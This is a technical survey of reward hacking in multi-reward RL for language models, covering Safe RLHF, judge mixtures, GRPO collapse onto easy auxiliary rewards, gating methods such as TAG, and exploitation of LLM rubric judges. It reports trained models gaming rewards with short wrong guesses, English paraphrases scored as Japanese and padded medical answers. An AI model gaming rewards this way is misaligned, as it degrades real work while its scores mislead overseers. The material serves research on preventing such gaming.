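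The method also requires some access to true reward to find the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues tried to reduce the number of runs by searching for the targets within a single run, checking true reward at intervals. This worked well, although with only two rewards the search may have started near a good pair of targets by luck.

These results support capping each reward more than they support adding rewards, because the experiment did not compare one objective with two. The method also doesn't need several objectives. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied it to a single learned reward model. With the original way of bounding the multiplier, the multiplier responded too slowly once the policy had met the constraint, so the researchers clipped it between −1 and 1 instead.

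### A separate cost model for harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the objectives during data collection. Crowd workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. With a single label, each worker had to weigh helpfulness against safety, and workers weighed them differently.

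The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons train a *cost model*, whose score C is higher for more harmful answers. In addition to the comparison loss, the cost model is trained with the loss −log σ(s · C) for each answer, where s is +1 if the answer is harmful and −1 if it is safe. This sets the zero point, which comparisons alone don't determine, so a positive cost means the model predicts harm. A constraint needs a fixed zero point because its threshold would otherwise have no meaning.

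Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but this was too hard to enforce, so they constrained the average. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 would meet a limit of zero, because their average is −0.1. An adjustable margin can tighten the limit. Later methods replace the average with stronger conditions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that guarantees safety with high probability and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

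Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model over three rounds of data collection and training. Crowd workers' judgments showed that the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. The improvement was not due to the constraint alone, because from the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

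A more informative comparison used seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from Safe RLHF's moving multiplier. Training on a single overall preference made the model more helpful but improved safety much less than Safe RLHF did.

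This is good evidence that separate judgements can correct a specification error, since they contain information that an overall preference hides. Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness and safety at the end of training and did not test whether true reward fell while the learned scores kept rising, so their results aren't evidence about overoptimisation.

### Mixtures of judges

Constraints can also come from judges that check particular requirements. *The Perfect Blend* (2024), by Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, introduced Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which combines reward models with a *mixture of judges*, some of them fixed rules and others language models. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), training starts with a phase of direct preference optimisation, after which the policy maximises its reward while the judges enforce the constraints.

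A rule-based judge can add information that raters' preferences lack. For example, a program that checks a final answer won't accept a wrong one just because it is well written. But running several judges and reward models takes more computation.

*Scaling Multi-Objective Optimization* (He, 2024) describes experiments that trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task at once, including conversation, reasoning and safety. CGPO improved on standard methods by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult questions. These figures measure average quality. Xu and colleagues also report that CGPO prevented the severe reward hacking they saw with PPO on popular coding benchmarks, which is more direct evidence about hacking. However, CGPO changes the training algorithm as well as the number of objectives, so the comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the contribution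 of the judges.

### Preference and attribute scores in one model

Designers can also build several objectives into one reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It gives each response separate scores for attributes such as honesty, verbosity and safety. A small gating network sets the weights according to the context, so safety can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The resulting score is still a weighted sum, so a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. With only 8 billion parameters, ArmoRM came close to a 340-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, but accuracy on a benchmark doesn't measure reward hacking.

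Attribute ratings are harder to collect than simple preferences, so attribute models tend to be less accurate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to get the benefits of both kinds of data in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their model, SMORM, has one shared network with two outputs. The first is a preference score, trained on comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second predicts ratings of several attributes and is trained with squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the comparisons and ratings can come from different datasets.

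The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold judge to measure reward hacking under both PPO and best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405. The policy and most of the reward models had 2 billion parameters. When training and test prompts came from the same dataset, gold reward under PPO rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with SMORM. On prompts from a different dataset, SMORM also did best, and gold reward under PPO fell with ODIN, which corrects only for length.

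Training the preference and attribute models separately and combining their scores gave mixed results. Gold reward rose steadily under PPO, but with best-of-n sampling the combination did worse than the preference model alone. An extra objective can therefore make results worse if its scores are poor. Joint training made the attribute scores much better, raising their accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0% to 79.9% in one comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model.

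Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that several attributes make a reward harder to exploit because the policy must improve on all of them at once. Their own results indicate instead that the benefit comes mainly from the attribute ratings used in training, which improved the network's internal representation and so made the preference score more accurate. SMORM worked about as well when the policy's reward was the preference score alone as when it was the average of preference and attribute scores, and the preference score alone doesn't require the policy to satisfy separate objectives.

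The researchers offer a theorem to explain this. If attribute ratings tend to rise with preference, then

average attribute score ≥ c · (preference score) − ε,

for some constants c and ε. A high preference score would then ensure reasonable attribute scores. But the theorem does not require ε to be small, and with a large ε the inequality rules out very little. The experiments are better evidence, and they concern estimation error, since the gold judge defines true reward. They show that information about several qualities can make a single reward more robust, which is a different benefit from making the policy satisfy several rewards at once.

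## How combining rewards can itself cause reward hacking

Designers add reward channels to cover what the main reward misses, but training on the combined reward can lead a policy to neglect the main task. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Both channels measure what the designers intended, and some answers earn both points. If the model learns that a nine-token guess always earns the brevity point, its total reward can rise while it solves fewer problems. Researchers use the term *aggregation-induced reward hacking* for cases where every channel is meaningful but the total rises as performance on the main task gets worse.

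Under Li and colleagues' formal definition, the failure occurs if, for every policy that maximises the combined reward, some other policy has a lower combined reward but a higher true reward. This is a specification error in the aggregation rule. More accurate channel scores would not correct it, because the scores are already right.

A flawed channel is a different problem from the short-guess example, where no score was faulty, though the training curves may look similar. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example it paraphrased the English sentence in English and got a readability score of 0.99, compared with 0.40 for an actual Japanese translation.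 A better readability score would have closed this loophole.

### A run in which accuracy fell as total reward rose

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with GRPO. They added three rewards with equal weights. A response could earn one point for a correct final answer, one for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, and one for its length. Responses of up to 2,800 tokens received the full point for length, and this reward fell to zero at 3,000 tokens.

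Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The model was now often giving short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earned 2 points each.

A correct answer that also met the format and length requirements would have earned 3 points, so the policy had not found the best way to raise its total. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy was trapped because, once most responses are neat but wrong, few groups contain a correct response for GRPO to reinforce.

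The test results support this explanation. Across three sets of competition and school problems, the policy trained with fixed weights averaged 37.5% for accuracy, 94.4% for format and 94.2% for length. A rival method, which gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved, reached 51.2%, 95.6% and 95.5%. Because the fixed-weight policy scored lower on all three, it was worse even by the weighted total it was trained to maximise.

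### Adapting the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each channel it tracks the running average μ, the standard deviation s and the latest change in the average, Δ. If m is the mean of all the channels' averages, a channel's priority is the product of three factors:

- **Shortfall:** softplus(5(m − μ)), which is large when the channel lags behind the others.
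- **Volatility:** 1 + s/μ, which is large when the channel's scores vary widely relative to their average.
- **Lack of progress:** softplus(−5Δ), which is large when the average is falling.

Here softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), which is smooth and always positive. The constants are the default settings for the mathematics runs. AMRP rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.09, format and length average 0.94 each, and none of these averages is changing. If every score is 0 or 1, accuracy gets a weight of 2.87 and the other two get 0.06 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length then scores 0.13 points instead of 2.

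In the Qwen3 experiment, replacing fixed weights with AMRP raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 60.7%, compared with 55.9% before training. However, it lowered format compliance from 94.4% to 70.2% and the length score from 94.2% to 69.3%. The trade-off was starkest on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 6.8% to 32.0% and format compliance fell from 93.4% to 42.7%. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, so many responses reached the token limit before closing their tags.

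The AMRP policy scores lower than the one trained with fixed weights on the original equal-weighted total, at about 2.00 points against 2.26. It is better only if accuracy matters more than the equal weights implied. AMRP favours whichever channel lags, regardless of which matters most, and in these runs that channel was accuracy. Designers can add their own preference by multiplying the priorities by fixed factors. With accuracy favoured two to one over each of the other channels, AMRP reached 60.2% accuracy, compared with 45.9% when the same ratio was used as fixed weights.

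Each of these figures comes from a single run. The default settings also gave the highest average accuracy of the 12 combinations tried, and the other 11 ranged from 54.5% to 59.1%. The gain over fixed weights is therefore much more certain than the gain over the starting model. *SAW* (2026) proposes another adaptive method, based on the mean and standard deviation of each reward in a batch. It describes a similar problem, in which small fluctuations in rewards the policy has nearly mastered can obscure rare successes on a harder one.

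### Why GRPO favours the easier reward

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO can drift towards an easy reward even when the policy starts out favouring the main task. Their model has one prompt, a main reward and an auxiliary reward, each worth 0 or 1, and three kinds of response:

- The *null* response earns nothing.
- The *easy* response always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the main reward with probability η.
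- The *hard* response earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

The theorem covers every aggregation rule that treats the two rewards alike, never penalises an extra success, and gives a higher combined reward for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO moves any starting policy towards always giving the easy response.

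In the proof, the easy and hard responses have the same chance of earning both rewards. In the remaining cases, the easy response always earns one reward, while the hard response earns one only with probability ρ. The rule counts either reward equally, so the easy response has the higher average advantage.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy response earns an average total reward of 1.10 and is correct 10% of the time, while the hard one earns 1.01 and is correct 91% of the time. GRPO therefore favours the easy response, which earns 0.09 more total reward but is correct 81 percentage points less often.

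Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the designers want. If they value brevity as much as correctness, the easy response really is better. If the true reward gives the main task weight w₁ and the auxiliary task weight w₂, hacking occurs when ρw₁ > w₂.

The theorem describes the average update, without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty, and it allows unlimited training time. In one of the paper's examples, the easy response takes a million updates to become dominant. The theorem also assumes that ρ stays fixed, whereas real training makes a policy better at the main task. If ρ equals 1, the outcome depends on whether the easy or the hard response was more common at the start. The theorem shows a pressure towards collapse, but it doesn't show that every run will collapse.

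### Why a small weight may not help

Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight may not prevent reward hacking, because GRPO can cancel the weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy writes eight incorrect responses to a hard problem, and two of them are short. The table shows the calculation for two weights on brevity.

| Weight on brevity | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of short responses | Advantage of the others |
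|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 twice, 0 six times | 0.025 | 0.043 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 twice, 0 six times | 0.225 | 0.390 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The auxiliary reward's weight multiplies both the amount by which the short responses' reward exceeds the group's mean and the standard deviation that divides it, so the weight cancels out. If K of n responses earn the auxiliary reward and none earns the main one, each of those K gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), however small the weight is.

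The weight does matter when the group contains a correct response. If one of the other six responses is correct, and correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the correct response gets +2.62 and the short ones get −0.13 each. A small brevity weight therefore works only on problems the policy sometimes solves.

Groups without a correct response can be very common. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the starting Qwen3-4B model answered 4.9% of held-out problems correctly. Even if all the problems were equally hard, two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct response, and the share is higher when difficulty varies. AMRP's weights have the same weakness under GRPO, because a low weight on format and length has little effect when every answer in the group is wrong.

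A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which preserves the weight. In the theoretical model, the hard response then wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the main weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO with language models only at equal weights, so they did not check this prediction in practice. Increasing a weight can also be ineffective for other reasons. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that giving a quality more weight did not improve it.

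### MO-GRPO and GDPO

Two similar methods standardise each reward separately before adding them, but they address different problems.

MO-GRPO addresses differences in scale between rewards. When GRPO standardises a sum of rewards, the reward with the larger variance dominates the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. In the Japanese translation experiment, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training. It preferred the GRPO policy's translations to the starting model's in 35.6% of comparisons, and the MO-GRPO policy's in 68.8%.

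*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses GRPO's loss of information about how much better one response is than another. With two responses to a prompt and two rewards worth 0 or 1, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it earns one more reward than the other response or two more. GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage when it earns two more. Like MO-GRPO, GDPO standardises each reward within each group of responses to the same prompt. It then multiplies the results by the designers' weights, adds them, and standardises the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

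This order also stops the weight from cancelling within a group. In the example with two short wrong answers, their advantage before the final step is 0.17 when the weight is 0.1 and 1.56 when the weight is 0.9. The final step rescales all the groups in the batch in the same way.

GDPO still doesn't prioritise one reward over another when their weights are equal. If every response in a group earns exactly one of two rewards, the two standardised scores cancel, so a correct but long answer gets the same zero advantage as a wrong but short one. Liu and colleagues cite such a group as a case where GDPO preserves the difference between responses, but their formula doesn't do so with equal weights.

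Their experiments also show that training can still favour the easier reward at first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the model reached the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. It then recovered more of the lost correctness under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. On AIME, the starting model scored 29.8%, compared with 23.1% after GRPO training and 29.4% after GDPO training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit under either method.

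Yuan and colleagues tested GDPO independently on their three-reward mathematics task. With equal weights, accuracy was 52.5%, above GRPO's 37.5% but below the starting model's 55.9%. Adding AMRP to GDPO raised accuracy to 57.2%. PPO with equal weights reached 54.3%, so equal weights alone did not cause the collapse in the GRPO run. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO's standardisation still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other.

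### Gating the auxiliary rewards

*Gating* gives an auxiliary reward only when the response succeeds at the main task. Developers used gating before Li and colleagues analysed it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier method, LASER, that gives a length bonus only to correct responses. Liu and colleagues combined a gated length reward with GDPO on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, that share was 85.6%.

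Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). One channel serves as the *anchor*, and the training reward with a single auxiliary channel is

anchor · (1 + λ · auxiliary) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. If eight responses are all wrong, they all earn 0 and training does not favour the short ones.

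In the same theoretical model, Li and colleagues prove that TAG leads GRPO to the hard response from any starting policy, provided the main reward is the anchor, η is below 1 and ρ is above zero. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward has the lowest possible score, so it never gets a positive advantage. The result holds for any positive λ.

Gating can also work with graded scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends a smooth gate for an agent that answers questions by searching. If F is a score for how well the answer matches the reference, the reward is

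F + F · σ(F) · (sum of the auxiliary scores).

The auxiliary scores are multiplied by 0 when the answer is completely wrong, by 0.31 when F = 0.5 and by 0.73 when F = 1, so a partly wrong answer can still earn some auxiliary reward.

### Comparing the rules

Li and colleagues compared these rules on mathematics problems with known answers. One set of runs gave the auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens, and another gave it for a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. The reward for negative answers is flawed by design, so only the first set tests what happens when both rewards are reasonable.

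The table shows results for Qwen3-4B at the end of training. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt out of four (pass@4).

| Training reward | Brevity: solved | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: solved | Negative answers: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.005 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.039 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 1.000 |
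| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.041 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.761 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.919 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 1.000 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.041 |

When brevity was one of the rewards, every rule except TAG led the policy to write a nine-token guess. Only 1.1% of the starting model's answers were short enough to meet the target, but short answers were easy to learn because a policy that tries to write one always succeeds.

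The minimum failed for a different reason from the sum. It gives no reward for a correct answer over 200 tokens, so a lucky short guess earns more than careful reasoning. The Lagrangian version maximised correctness while requiring at least half the answers to earn the auxiliary reward. Once the policy met this target, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only objective. The policy still did not recover, probably because it no longer wrote any long reasoning for training to reinforce. Li and colleagues did not test the reverse, maximising brevity subject to a minimum level of correctness.

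The log-sigmoid sum did no better. When both rewards are either 0 or 1 and use the same transformation, it ranks responses by how many rewards they earn, and after GRPO's standardisation it gives exactly the same advantages as the equal sum. Its success with graded helpfulness and harmlessness scores therefore doesn't carry over to pass-or-fail checks. When a KL penalty was added to the equal sum, training still collapsed at a strength of 0.01, and the model learned almost nothing at a strength of 1.

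The 0.9 to 0.1 weighting worked for negative answers with Qwen3-4B but failed with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. On that model, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost entirely negative answers, and smaller weights only delayed this.

In the brevity experiments, the policy trained on the equal sum did worse than one trained on correctness alone, but it still solved more problems than the starting model. The starting model's answers averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so they were probably often cut off. In programming, where the auxiliary reward was for fast programs, training on the equal sum lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.459 before training to 0.350. TAG reached 0.595, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone, and its programs ran slightly faster.

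TAG's advantage also varied between models. When brevity was also rewarded, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.579 accuracy under the equal sum, 0.663 under TAG and 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.627 under TAG, above 0.6 under the Lagrangian rule and 0.766 when trained on correctness alone.

Li and colleagues also trained with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers together. They compared TAG with *rubric dropout*, which leaves out some of the rewards at random. Qwen3-4B's accuracy ended at 0.018 with both the equal sum and rubric dropout, 0.452 with TAG and 0.503 with correctness alone. With the equal sum and rubric dropout, every answer was short and negative. Random omission doesn't help much on hard problems because a group of answers judged on correctness alone gives no training signal when all of them are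 wrong, while answers in the other groups are still rewarded for being short or negative.

These experiments tested MO-GRPO with equal weights and did not include GDPO, so they provide no direct evidence about how GDPO would have performed.

### Choosing the anchor

Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the anchor automatically. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each channel for 300 steps, then measure the KL divergence per token between each trained copy and the starting model, using responses written by the trained copy. The channel with the smallest divergence becomes the anchor, and joint training then starts from the original model.

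The reasoning is that shortcuts, such as giving the same negative number every time, are very unlikely under the starting model, so a channel that rewards one should move the policy a long way. With Qwen3-4B, training on brevity alone gave a divergence of 4.18 per token, compared with 1.01 for correctness. The procedure picked correctness as the anchor in every setting. The direction of the KL divergence matters, because measuring it on the starting model's responses gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the anchor. The starting model rarely writes nine-token guesses, so its responses are a poor measure of how far the trained copy has moved towards them.

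Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence does not show that a channel is trustworthy. If the starting model already pads its answers, a reward for padding might change it very little and so become the anchor. In these experiments, the researchers already knew that correctness was the main objective, so they didn't need the procedure to identify it.

### Where gating can still fail

A gate has no effect when every response in a group passes the main check. *CONCUR* (2026) points out that the auxiliary reward alone then determines the advantages. If all eight answers are correct and two are short, the short ones again get an advantage of 1.73, whatever the value of λ. This is less harmful than rewarding wrong answers, but a model that learns to answer briefly on easy problems may do the same on hard ones. With TAG, 55% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short, and most of those were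 wrong. Its accuracy was 0.282, compared with 0.310 when it was trained on correctness alone.

Li and colleagues also used simpler rewards than many developers do. They created the auxiliary channels for the study, and every reward was either 0 or 1. Under a strict 200-token limit, shortening an answer from 400 tokens to 250 earns no reward, whereas a graded reward could encourage gradual improvement. Their theorems also cover only two binary channels.

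Gating depends most on the quality of the anchor. In these experiments the anchor was correctness, which known answers and unit tests measured fairly reliably. If the anchor were a learned reward model, a response that it wrongly scored highly would also become eligible for the auxiliary rewards. Gating also requires the designers to put one objective first. Li and colleagues leave open how to handle several main objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when none should always take priority.

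## Rubrics with many criteria graded by a language model

Gating needs one reliable check to act as the anchor, and many open-ended questions have none. For these, developers often use a rubric, with a language model as the judge. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

[sum of wₖ · gₖ over positive weights + sum of |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ) over negative weights] / sum of all |wₖ|.

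A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a response earns the size of that weight by avoiding the fault. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for advice to see a doctor and −2 for an invented reference. A response with the correct dose, no advice and no invented reference earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An empty response earns 2/10 = 0.2. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this weighted scoring *explicit aggregation*. Under *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one overall score.

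A model can exploit a rubric even when each criterion counts for little. Medical rubrics in RubricHub, a dataset that several of the experiments below use, average about 30 criteria, so if the weights are equal, fooling the judge on one criterion adds only about 0.03 to the reward. But GRPO can turn even a lead of 0.03 into a full-sized advantage when the responses are otherwise equal. Some criteria, such as clear organisation, also recur from prompt to prompt, so one trick can raise the reward across the whole dataset. The same judge usually marks every criterion, so a weakness in that judge can affect them all.

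### When the judge gives credit for unmet criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimation error, where the judge credits criteria that a response does not meet, from specification error, where the rubric omits something that matters.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on medical and science prompts from RubricHub. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

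Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If ten criteria of equal weight gain credit and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, were no safer with the weak judge. Their exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

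The exploitation rate can rise simply because real improvement slows, leaving errors as a larger share of the new credits. But the weak judge's scores also kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

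The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts and found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits counted as exploitation under the strong judge may therefore be correct.

The researchers also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement, in 35% it credited something the response had only implied or left incomplete, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to study such weaknesses one at a time, by adding known biases to a judge and observing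 when a policy starts to exploit them.

### The self-internalisation gap

Running three leading models as a panel throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs only the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average over these responses of

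log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt and rubric),

divided by the length of y in tokens. The gap is negative on average. As it approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric as it would with it.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, close to the panel's own peak, while the training judge's scores showed no sign that training should stop. In the weak-judge medical runs at three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the training judge's peak. The practical benefit of using the gap was therefore small.

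The gap can't measure what the rubric omits, because it compares the policy with responses written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training even though the policy was getting worse in other ways.

### When the rubric omits what matters

The panel compared that trained policy with the original model on 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

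| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In a comparison across all four runs, overall quality still fell less with the strong training judge than with the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

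Mahmoud and colleagues trace the remaining harm to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight in their sample is on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% is on criteria that require the response to be correct or to avoid something. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an extreme example. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. The rubric calls for a brief answer, but it also requires the response to use two synonyms for the condition at least twice each, include a section on the upper age limit, and give a numbered list of anatomical factors.

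Criteria of this kind favour long answers because an extra sentence may satisfy another criterion and rarely undoes one already satisfied. Suppose a sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a 5-point criterion and a 10% chance of violating a 3-point criterion against errors. On average, it adds 1.0 point and loses 0.3, so training favours including it. Once a response has violated the criterion against errors, further false statements don't lower its score.

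During training with the strong judge, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also contained more false claims. This was apparently because they made more claims overall, since satisfying presence criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't prove the rubrics caused the decline.

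### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to change the reward. The method it proposes, FORK, splits a response into sentences and asks a judge whether each is factually correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, shared equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the judge, so repeating a point leaves less credit for each sentence that makes it.

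Let P be the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, and C the ordinary rubric reward. In its basic form, the FORK reward is

2PC / (P + C).

A response with P = 0.2 and C = 0.8 scores 0.32, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. A plain average would give both responses 0.5.

The table shows results for medical prompts with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPT-5.4 measured rubric coverage and compared each policy's answers with the original model's.

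| Training reward | Rubric coverage (%) | Win rate against original (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Rubric with more weight on prohibitions | 36.4 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| One overall preference | 27.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

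The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, probably because two criteria among about thirty carry little weight. Rewarding the judge's overall preference, without scoring each criterion separately, had almost as high a win rate as FORK but covered less of the rubric.

These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, under which the judge must score conciseness separately and mark down long lists that contain errors. One variant of FORK won 20.7% of comparisons under these instructions and 88.6% under another set. The researchers did not report how the standard rubric performed under the other set, so it is unclear how much harm other judges, or human readers, would see in its long answers.

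### Rubric dropout

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single estimate of what matters. *Rubric dropout* tries to prevent this by changing which criteria count at each training step:

1. For each prompt, leave out a random fraction f of the criteria, keeping at least three.
2. Score every response in the group on the remaining criteria, and divide by their total weight.
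3. Compute the GRPO advantages from these scores and update the policy.
4. Make a new random selection at the next step.

The judge still marks all the criteria in a single call, so the method adds no judging cost.

All responses in a group must share the same selection of criteria, or *mask*, so that identical responses get the same reward. Suppose two identical responses satisfy only criteria 1 to 3 of a six-criterion rubric. If the method scored one on criteria 1 to 3 and the other on criteria 4 to 6, their rewards would be 1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce the first and discourage the second.

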